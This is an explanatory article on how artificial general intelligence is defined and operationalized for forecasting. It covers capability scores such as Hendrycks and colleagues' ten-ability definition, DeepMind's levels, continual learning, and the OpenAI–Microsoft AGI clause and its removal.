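# Defining artificial general intelligence for forecasting, and reading reasoning breakthroughs as signals of it

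## What AGI means and what a forecast of it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of job, such as playing chess or diagnosing a disease. Several large AI companies say they aim to build AGI. Researchers and forecasters have given dates for its arrival that range from "already here" to the next century, but there is no agreed test that would show any of them to be right. A forecast date therefore depends on both how fast the forecaster thinks AI is improving and what they count as AGI, and a reader who sees only the date cannot separate the two.

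### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in Mark Gubrud's (1997) *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which argued that self-replicating nanotechnology and advanced AI would upset the balance between armed states. Gubrud meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can do almost any work in industry or war that would otherwise need a human mind, such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

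Gubrud also guessed that real systems would develop unevenly and bypass human equivalence altogether. This matters for every definition that compares machines with people, because if AI overtakes people at some tasks years before it catches up at others (researchers now call this a jagged profile), there may never be a time when it equals them.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with the same phrase without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Two AI researchers, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, were editing a book on AI with broad abilities, under the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel (2011) recalls that he thought this title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one "in 2002 or so", and that Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which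 Legg co-wrote with others at Google DeepMind, dates the suggestion to 2001. The obvious alternative, "strong AI", was already used in philosophy as John Searle's label for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

The definition in the finished book is looser than Gubrud's and does not mention jobs or armies. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) asked for "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", and for the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts and to learn to solve problems that systems "didn't know about at the time of their creation". In the opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel add that an AGI should get better at new types of problem as it meets more of them. They also remark that human intelligence is not all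 that general, since most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same task comes in a familiar social setting.

So the term had two meanings almost from the start. Several programs, each built for a single occupation, could produce much of the automated war economy that Gubrud feared without meeting Goertzel and Pennachin's requirement for learning.

### The kinds of definition now in use

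Later definitions gave AGI more meanings. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts them by what would count as achieving AGI. This works better than sorting by wording, because two definitions can both use the term "human-level" but require different things. A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety scores AI models on ten domains of human cognition (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, looks at how efficiently a system learns new skills. The forecasting site Metaculus runs two questions that depend on fixed lists of tests. Some critics decline to set any threshold.

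| Kind of definition | AGI has arrived when | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching human abilities | one system performs as well as a chosen group of people across the range of mental abilities | which people, and whether one weak ability spoils the result |
| Doing economically valuable work | AI outperforms people at most paid work | whether AI must be doing the work or only able to do it |
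| Learning new tasks efficiently | a system masters unfamiliar tasks from about as little experience as a person needs | how to make sure that a task is unfamiliar |
| Passing a list of tests | one system passes every test on the list | whether the list stands for anything beyond itself |
| Dropping the term | no such moment exists | what planners should watch for in its place |

These kinds of definition can lead to opposite conclusions about the same machine. Aguilera Briones took the claim that present systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against each family of definitions using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under the definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on psychological testing, learning or graded levels of capability. The economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that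 AI was replacing labor. The individual results deserve little weight because one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and AI systems have advanced since. The overall pattern is easier to trust because it has already appeared in a real dispute. When a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, critics largely accepted the team's account of what the model had done but disputed whether it counted as evidence of AGI.

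### The proposal to drop the term

Some researchers conclude that the term "AGI" does more harm than good. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. The first is the "illusion of consensus", in which people who use the same word assume they share a goal and so never argue about it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that a vague target leads to bad science because researchers can decide after the experiment what the result means. Nobody has said beforehand which outcome would count against the claim, so exploratory findings get published as confirmed ones. Even "general" has at least eight meanings in machine learning, including variety of tasks, variety of goals and performance on data that the model has never seen. They also object to definitions that present a value judgment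 as a technical matter. When OpenAI measures intelligence by economic output, it takes a position on what society should want from AI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would replace the single goal of AGI with many specific ones, chosen by a wider range of people. They do not expect a better benchmark to solve the term's problems, since researchers soon compete for the top score on any famous benchmark.

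Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that no threshold of capability sets off sudden effects, whichever definition of AGI one picks. They wrote in May 2025, when OpenAI's model o3 had revived the argument over whether AGI was already here. They thought the usual complaint about definitions missed the point, because people ought to recognize a momentous milestone without a definition. Their economic argument, in the version on their newsletter AI Snake Oil, is that a technology changes the economy only as it spreads through firms and institutions, which takes decades. On this view, if a company declared AGI tomorrow, businesses and policymakers would have no reason to do anything differently the day after.

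For forecasting, these are separate problems. Writing down exactly what will count as AGI resolves the vagueness that troubles Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, at least for that one question. It doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because little may happen on the day a precise definition is met.

Others reply that an imprecise target can still guide work and planning. Goertzel and Pennachin conceded in 2007 that general intelligence was "not a fully well-defined term" but maintained that its meaning was clear enough to direct research. Burnell and colleagues start from the same confusion as the critics but conclude that somebody should build the measurements, because policymakers cannot govern what they cannot track.

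This reply is stronger if AGI is far away. The serious estimates that Goertzel and Pennachin had heard by 2007 ran from five or ten years to centuries. A government planning its schools or pension system would want to know which end of that range was closer to the truth, and a disagreement over definitions that moved the date by a decade would hardly matter to it. The vagueness of the definition becomes a serious problem when some people expect AGI within a few years and others think it has already arrived. A planner is then better off asking about a narrower event.

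The defenders have less to say against Narayanan and Kapoor. They can point out that some contracts have made rights depend on the arrival of AGI, so a declaration could move money regardless of its effect on the wider economy. The larger disagreement is over the claim that adoption takes decades. That claim is strong for technologies that people have to install, learn and reorganize their work around. It is unclear whether it holds for a technology that could do much of the installing and reorganizing itself, and a person's view on this will largely determine how useful they find a date for AGI.

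### What a forecast consists of

A full forecast of AGI gives, for each year, the probability that AGI will have arrived by then. A single predicted year leaves out most of this information. The probability cannot fall from one year to the next, and it may level off below 100% if the forecaster thinks AGI might never arrive.

The median is the year in which the chance that AGI has arrived reaches 50%. The quartiles are the years in which it reaches 25% and 75%, so the forecaster puts half of the total probability between them. Two forecasters can share a median of 2040 but differ widely in how sure they are. One with quartiles of 2037 and 2043 is fairly sure, while one with quartiles of 2030 and 2080 has little idea when AGI will arrive.

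A conditional forecast gives the chance of the event on the assumption that something else is true. Suppose that a forecaster puts AGI by 2040 at 60% if the supply of computer chips keeps growing and at 20% if it stalls, and thinks growth 75% likely. The overall chance is then

0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50

and the forecaster's median is 2040. Anyone who quotes only the 60% has made the forecast sound more confident than it is. A condition can also sit inside the question, where readers easily miss it. If a forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and someone asks when it will come *given* that it comes before 2100, the median answer is the year in which the original chance reaches 40%, which is half of 80%. That year comes earlier than the forecaster's ordinary median.

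Changing the definition of AGI can change a forecast date just as easily. Ruth and Omar, two invented forecasters, agree about everything to do with AI progress, and both hold the beliefs in this table.

| Chance that it has happened | One system can do any task done at a computer as well as a typical professional | AI does most of the paid computer work that people did in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2031 | 2039 |
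| 50% | 2035 | 2045 |
| 75% | 2044 | 2060 |

Ruth uses "AGI" for the event in the middle column and tells a journalist 2035. Omar uses it for the event in the right column and says 2045. Their dates are ten years apart because both believe firms will need about a decade to hand the work over. If the journalist asked each of them to date both events, they would give the same answers. With only one date from each, they look in print like an optimist and a sceptic.

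Forecasters can also seem to agree when they don't, which is harder to spot. A third forecaster might expect much slower progress but use "AGI" for something easier than Ruth's event. That forecaster could also answer 2035, and Ruth would wrongly think they agreed.

Real forecasts show far wider gaps than Ruth and Omar's. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys with a median forecast of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

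### From a word to a test

Operationalizing a vague concept means replacing it with a test that observers can apply and agree on. In the field's best-known example, from 1950, Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. Pennachin and Goertzel regard that test as sufficient for general intelligence but not necessary. They argue that a capable machine without a body might be unconvincing about having the flu, just as a person would be unconvincing as a pocket calculator. A test can also be too lenient, so that a system passes after learning the test and little else. Aguilera Briones points out that even a plain phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" requires someone to specify which humans, which tasks, and the conditions under which both sides work.

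Resolution criteria are the written conditions under which a forecasting question counts as answered. Good criteria name the evidence and the judge in advance, so that people who disagree about AI can still agree afterwards on who was right. But questions that are easier to settle tend to be further from what people meant by AGI. For example, a question about an exam score will get a clear answer, but people who forecast it are predicting the score rather than AGI.

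A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. If the tasks have leaked into a model's training data, the model may score well by recalling the answers. So Burnell and colleagues want tests that developers have never seen and results that an independent party has checked.

A harness is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and gives it tools. The same model can score very differently in two harnesses. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model with a gain that came from its harness to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because they were given a calculator. They would still test the whole system, since companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together and people will use the whole system. A benchmark score therefore measures a model and a harness together, and if a forecasting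 question names a score without saying which harnesses are allowed, people could later dispute how it resolves.

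## AGI as the abilities of an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt so far to turn a comparison with human abilities into a test. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of mental skills. The paper scores AI systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% is AGI.

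The 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio; the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory of intelligence behind the score; and Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI models who had already proposed his own ten-task test. Their definition leaves out physical skills. They also say the score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate, which separates their definition from the economic ones.

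### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

The theory is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of test results using factor analysis, a method that groups tests by how their scores correlate. If people who do well on one vocabulary test also do well on another, but their scores on shape-rotation puzzles follow a different pattern, psychologists infer that the vocabulary tests measure one ability and the puzzles measure another.

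CHC theory arranges the abilities in three layers. The top layer is a general factor, written *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who are good at one kind of mental task to be good at others. The middle layer consists of broad abilities such as working memory, and the bottom layer consists of dozens of narrow ones, such as remembering a string of digits. Nearly all major intelligence tests given one-on-one now follow this scheme.

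Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten broad abilities from the theory, gave each 10% of the total, and divided each into narrower abilities with their own points. One of the ten, on-the-spot reasoning, means solving problems for which the test-taker has no ready method. Induction carries four of its ten points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what others know or believe) carry two each, and planning and adaptation carry one each. One theory-of-mind question describes a can of chips that has gone moldy inside, and the examiner asks whether a shopper who picks it up is likely to know. For adaptation, the examiner uses the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker must work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. The ARC-AGI puzzles, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, also come under this heading.

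The tasks for long-term memory storage span days. The examiner might ask the system to name someone it met yesterday or describe the main conflict in a film it saw last weekend.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. They argue that this will last better than a fixed dataset, and they advise graders to reword questions in case a developer has trained on them. But two graders can give the same system different totals, so a forecasting question that depended on this score would have to name the grader.

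These are the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave to two OpenAI models:

| Ability (10% each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | from recognizing letters to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
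| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | lasting learning from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
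| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the definition's website, so the latest figure there is for a system from 2025.

GPT-5's score of 57% means that it passed tasks worth 57 points out of 100, not that it outperformed 57% of people. Full marks also require more than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered every area tested, which is more than a college degree implies. Plenty of educated people would fall short, and a deaf professor would lose most of the points for auditory processing.

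The total rose by 30 points in two years, but the gains were uneven. Ten points came from vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked, and 17 more came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. Long-term memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve at all. A straight line through the two scores reaches 100% in 2028, but there is reason to distrust it, because reaching 100% would require progress in the abilities that have not improved.

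### How to add up a jagged profile

People who accept all ten scores could still disagree about the total, because it depends on how the abilities are grouped. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics account for 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. If the designers had counted those three as one ability, leaving eight of equal weight, the same results would have given GPT-5 a total of 47%.

A plain average also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the result zero, so GPT-5 and GPT-4 both score 0%.

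Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looked for something between these extremes. He used a family of averages controlled by a number *p*:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Each *s* is the percentage score on one ability. M(p) is the plain average when *p* is 1, approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. Weak scores lower the geometric mean more than the plain average, and lower the harmonic mean even more. Fourati's "coherence" score is the average of M(p) over *p* from −1 to 1.

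| Way of combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's coherence score | 7% | 24% |

Fourati's plain average for GPT-5 is one point above the 57% in the earlier table. A geometric mean that includes a zero must be zero, so Fourati gets 16% by replacing each zero with a millionth of full marks. Using 1% instead of a millionth would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to about 39% and would also raise the coherence score. The 24% coherence score therefore depends partly on an arbitrary constant.

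Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on a difficult language benchmark. These results are closer to the models' coherence scores than to their averages. This is weak evidence, since a different pair of benchmarks could have matched the averages instead.

He also applies the geometric mean within each ability. GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning then drops from 70% to 19% because it failed the card-sorting task, and its score for auditory processing drops from 60% to nearly zero because it scored zero on phonetics, rhythm and music. This seems too harsh, since many capable adults can't keep a beat, and a deaf professor with no score for auditory processing would get zero overall.

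Some penalty for unevenness still makes sense. Averages work reasonably well for people because human abilities tend to be correlated, so someone with a high average is unlikely to score zero on any of them. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and zero for memory storage, so its average is a poor guide to what it can do.

The choice of average also affects what a forecaster should expect on the way to AGI. Suppose GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0% to 30% of full marks and nothing else changed, an improvement that Fourati also simulates. The plain average would rise from 57% to 60%, while the geometric mean would jump from 0% to 54%. A forecaster who tracks the plain average will therefore see AGI approach gradually, but one who tracks the geometric mean may see no progress for years and then a sudden leap when researchers solve the last missing ability.

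### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

Google DeepMind's researchers have produced two schemes of their own. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grade systems by how well they perform and how general they are. Above Level 0, which is no AI, there are five levels of performance:

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
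- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

Two of the scheme's principles, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, are that evaluators should judge what a system can do rather than how it does it, and that a system can qualify before anyone deploys it.

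A narrow system can reach a high level long before a general one does. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a table of examples that puts AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, at Superhuman, but lists even Competent AGI as "not yet achieved". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, places systems of about 2024 at only Emerging AGI.

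According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think the scheme is wrong to class every system as either narrow or general, and they propose five grades of generality based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. Having only two categories is a weakness for anyone trying to date AGI's arrival, because Competent AGI requires median performance on *most* tasks and an evaluator cannot record how close a system is to "most". Requiring only "most" tasks also makes the standard more lenient than that of Hendrycks and colleagues, under which a single failed ability keeps a system below 100%.

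In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and others who developed the levels, proposed a more detailed framework. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Mathematics and general knowledge, where GPT-5 did so well, are not separate faculties. Neither is speed, because it depends partly on hardware, though Burnell and colleagues would still measure it.

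The main advance is the comparison with people, which Burnell and colleagues consider weak in earlier work. Testers would give the same private tasks, under the same conditions, to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school diploma in the United States). For each faculty, they would report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no total score.

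Burnell and colleagues describe several possible profiles without making any of them the threshold for AGI. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten can match at least half of the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in it. Being above the median on all ten is a strict standard that few people would meet. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would meet it (½¹⁰ = 1/1,024). Human abilities are correlated, so the true share would be larger, but still well below half.

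Burnell and colleagues profiled three hypothetical systems and no real ones. They say good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Many of the best tests for the other faculties are public, so leaked answers are a risk.

### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

GPT-4's reading and writing scores show why this is in doubt. It got full marks for writing and none for letters, a category that includes filling the gap in "do_r". That combination would be puzzling in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues trace the failure to tokens, the chunks of text, often several letters long, in which a language model receives its input. On their account, a spelling question that tests how well a person reads was instead measuring an effect of how GPT-4 receives text.

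Construct validity is psychologists' term for whether a test measures what it claims to measure. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), the evidence for it comes from showing that the test covers the whole ability, that its scores correlate with an outside measure of that ability, and that they correlate with related tests but not with unrelated ones. Decades of research have supplied such evidence for people, but Aguilera Briones points out that it does not automatically carry over to machines. A standard procedure makes the results repeatable, but someone still has to show that equal scores mean equal ability in a person and a machine, a property called measurement invariance.

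Some evidence suggests that AI models have a general factor like the human one. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) treated 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 as test-takers and 14 benchmarks as their tests. Every pair among the eight benchmarks he compared was positively correlated. On a core set of five benchmarks, with data for 19 models, a single factor explained 90% of the variation in scores, but this share fell to 77% by 2024. Krakauer takes the decline as a sign that models are becoming more specialized, though they still share a general ability.

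This supports using *g* as a rough description of AI models, but it gives little support to the ten-part score. The sample is small, and the shared factor may largely reflect how much computation went into training each model. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies which found that performance closely tracks training computation. A common factor also does not show that machine abilities divide into the same parts as human abilities do in CHC theory.

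Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they test each narrow ability directly. They don't infer a model's memory from its mathematical ability, so it matters less whether the two are correlated. This is a good answer when a system fails a test. If it can't remember yesterday's conversation, it lacks something that an educated adult has, whatever the structure of its other abilities. But a system that passes every listed task might still fail on others.

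Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why a pass is harder to interpret than a failure. A high score on a legal test may show general legal reasoning, or only an ability to answer questions when the examiner supplies the relevant text. The score fits both explanations equally well, and only a test that makes the system find the current law itself can distinguish them. Reynolds cites companies that overreached by advertising their legal research tools as free of hallucinations because of how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. Burnell and colleagues also accept that researchers have not yet established how each of their ten faculties affects practical work. For now, these tests are better at ruling AGI out than at confirming it.

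### Continual learning, and whether notes count as memory

GPT-5 scored zero only on continual learning, the ability to learn lastingly from new experience after training has ended. People in the field often name this ability as missing. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. Whatever a user tells the model goes into its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, and is gone in the next session unless the harness saves it.

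The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this his main argument for later AGI in a 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. In his view, people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their mistakes over months, while a model's abilities stay roughly the same. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing instructions for the next. No student would learn to play from reading the instructions, however good they became.

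Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, agrees about the gap but expects AGI sooner. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he named continual learning, memory and unreliable reasoning as unsolved problems in April 2026. Yet in December 2025 he had estimated that AGI, in the sense of human-level AI, was five to ten years away, and by May 2026 his estimate was around 2030. It then moved to 2028 or 2029. He and Patel both treat continual learning as necessary. Patel saw it as a reason for caution while Hassabis kept bringing his date forward because they differ over how soon researchers will solve it, not because they define AGI differently.

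Others doubt that much is left to solve. A system with a long context window and a file of saved notes could look up a name from yesterday or a film from last weekend, much as people use notebooks, and so pass many of the tasks that GPT-5 failed. Morris and colleagues' principle of judging capabilities rather than processes favors this view. Burnell and colleagues also want to measure how well a system keeps track of information, regardless of how it does so.

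Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strong ability compensates for a weak one. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fail on work that needs weeks of accumulated background. A search tool can find facts in a database but does not give the model a growing memory of its own experience. They suggest that a real solution might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it works.

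The answer probably differs between facts and skills. Notes are a good substitute for remembering a shopping list, and it would be odd not to credit a machine for using a method that people use every day. Skills are harder to write down. Burnell and colleagues point out that in people the ability to learn skills can be separate from the ability to learn facts, so a system that can learn facts with notes has not shown that it can learn skills. Patel's saxophone students are an example of this.

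Whether graders allow notes could affect the score more than most technical advances. If they allowed notes and GPT-5 earned full marks for memory storage, its plain total would rise from 57% to 67%, and its geometric mean from 0% to 61%. To make such tests fair, Burnell and colleagues suggest giving the human participants the same tools as the machine. They also warn that tools can change what a test measures. For example, a history quiz taken with internet access tests the ability to search.

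Their condition suggests an experiment that could settle much of the dispute. A system and a newly hired person, each with their own notes, would do the same unfamiliar job for several weeks, and examiners would compare how much each improved. The evidence from 2026 is weaker than what such an experiment would provide. Burnell and colleagues listed learning among the areas with large gaps in available tests, and Hassabis's remarks are the judgment of one well-informed person with a stake in the outcome. A forecaster who makes AGI depend on continual learning is therefore predicting when systems will gain an ability that researchers cannot yet measure well.

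## AGI as economic output and the OpenAI-Microsoft contract

A definition based on work avoids the argument over whether notes count as memory, because how a system remembers things doesn't matter if it does a job better than people do. OpenAI takes this approach in its Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traces the Charter to April 2018 in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

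In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which amounts to a median forecast less than two years away. To know whether the promise applied, OpenAI would need to forecast AGI and know what the definition of AGI meant.

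OpenAI's wording has varied. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and does not mention work. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats the mission of making AGI benefit humanity but does not define AGI. Fortune (2025) paraphrases OpenAI's definition as the ability to do most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks at least as well as a human. That is an easier standard than the Charter's because it excludes manual work and allows AI to match humans rather than outperform them.

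### What "most" work could mean

Imagine an economy with three occupations and an AI that outperforms people at everything accountants do and nothing that nurses or drivers do.

| Occupation | Kinds of task | Hours worked per week | Hourly wage | Weekly wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 60 | 300 | $70 | $21,000 |
| Nurses | 30 | 200 | $40 | $8,000 |
| Drivers | 10 | 500 | $20 | $10,000 |
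| **Accountants' share** | **60%** | **30%** | | **54%** |

The AI outperforms people at most work if work is measured by kinds of task or by wages, but not by hours. The task count also depends on how finely the list divides the work, since splitting "driving" into 60 smaller tasks would reverse the result.

AI can change wages, which seem the natural measure of economic value. If competition from the AI cuts accountants' pay to $40 an hour, their weekly wages fall to $12,000 out of a total of $30,000, or 40%. The AI then no longer outperforms people at most work by value, although it is as capable as before. A forecaster could prevent this by fixing the weights at one year's wages, but the Charter does not specify a year.

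The definition also requires a system to be "highly autonomous". An AI that prepares better tax returns than an accountant may not qualify if a person needs to check each one. *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, in The Daily Star, adds that it is unclear whether anyone can measure a system's performance before employers put it to work. Law or ethics might keep a capable system out of some jobs for years.

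### The clause that made AGI worth money

These gaps became a commercial problem because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft depended on the term AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the condition at the time because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

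OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI. VentureBeat reported that any system the board declared to be AGI would fall outside Microsoft's licenses. OpenAI could therefore decide when it was released from some of its obligations to Microsoft. Fortune reported in 2025 that Microsoft feared OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

A profit threshold could have constrained that judgment. In December 2024, in a passage Willison quotes, The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under the reported terms, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this threshold as an addition to a definition much like the Charter's, and on that reading profit alone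 would not have been enough.

The reported wording would still have left room for dispute. A system can be able to generate $100 billion before it has earned anything, so someone would have had to estimate its future profits. Waiting for the actual profits might have taken a long time. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

The threshold comes from press reports about documents OpenAI gave to investors. The companies' pages confirm only that a contractual definition existed. In a joint statement, which Willison dates to February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said the definition and the process for applying it were unchanged, but did not state the definition.

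By June 2025, Microsoft wanted to remove the clause and OpenAI was refusing, according to Arab News' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025). They compromised that October, agreeing that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025; Microsoft, 2025). The deal also reduced the effect of a declaration, because Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI earlier.

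On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published identical terms for another amendment, which replaced the AGI conditions with calendar dates.

| What was at stake | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | through 2032, including models built after AGI | through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's license | until AGI | ended |
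| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | until the panel verifies AGI | through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | not mentioned |

The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. It says the payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) take to mean that the AGI clause is gone. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported that reading in September 2026 when he said the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement.

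The companies said they wanted simplicity and predictability, and they renegotiated cloud services and exclusivity at the same time, so the new terms don't establish that they gave up because AGI is impossible to define. Still, they had tried leaving the decision to a board, reportedly tried a profit figure, and then appointed a panel before settling on dates that require no judgment about AI. The change also weakens one reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AGI is not a milestone, because the best-known contract that made payments depend on a declaration of AGI no longer does so.

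### The lawsuit that could have tested the definition

A court might have ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, alleged in his *Complaint* (2024) that it was, and that Microsoft's license therefore didn't cover it. He cited its exam scores, including the 90th percentile on the bar exam and 77% on an advanced sommelier test. He also quoted Microsoft researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete version of an AGI system. Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* reports that he asked for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence".

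Musk's evidence did not fit the Charter's definition well. A model can pass a law exam without being able to run a case, and practicing law is a small part of paid work. The complaint also described AGI as a machine with "intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human", which is closer to the definitions based on mental abilities. A court ruling on the question would first have had to choose between the two definitions.

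It never did. Musk refiled the case in federal court a few months later, and in May 2026 nine jurors found that he had sued too late, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it immediately. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

Even a trial on the merits would probably not have addressed the definition of AGI, because jurors could have decided the remaining issues without it. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that those issues were whether OpenAI's founders had misused Musk's donations and broken their promises to him.

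### Two ways to test AI on paid work

Researchers have tried to measure economic capability directly. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI selected 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

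The main score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work wins or ties. The best model in the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under 50%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI designed the benchmark and published these last two scores for its own models, so the scores would be more convincing if an outside group reproduced them.

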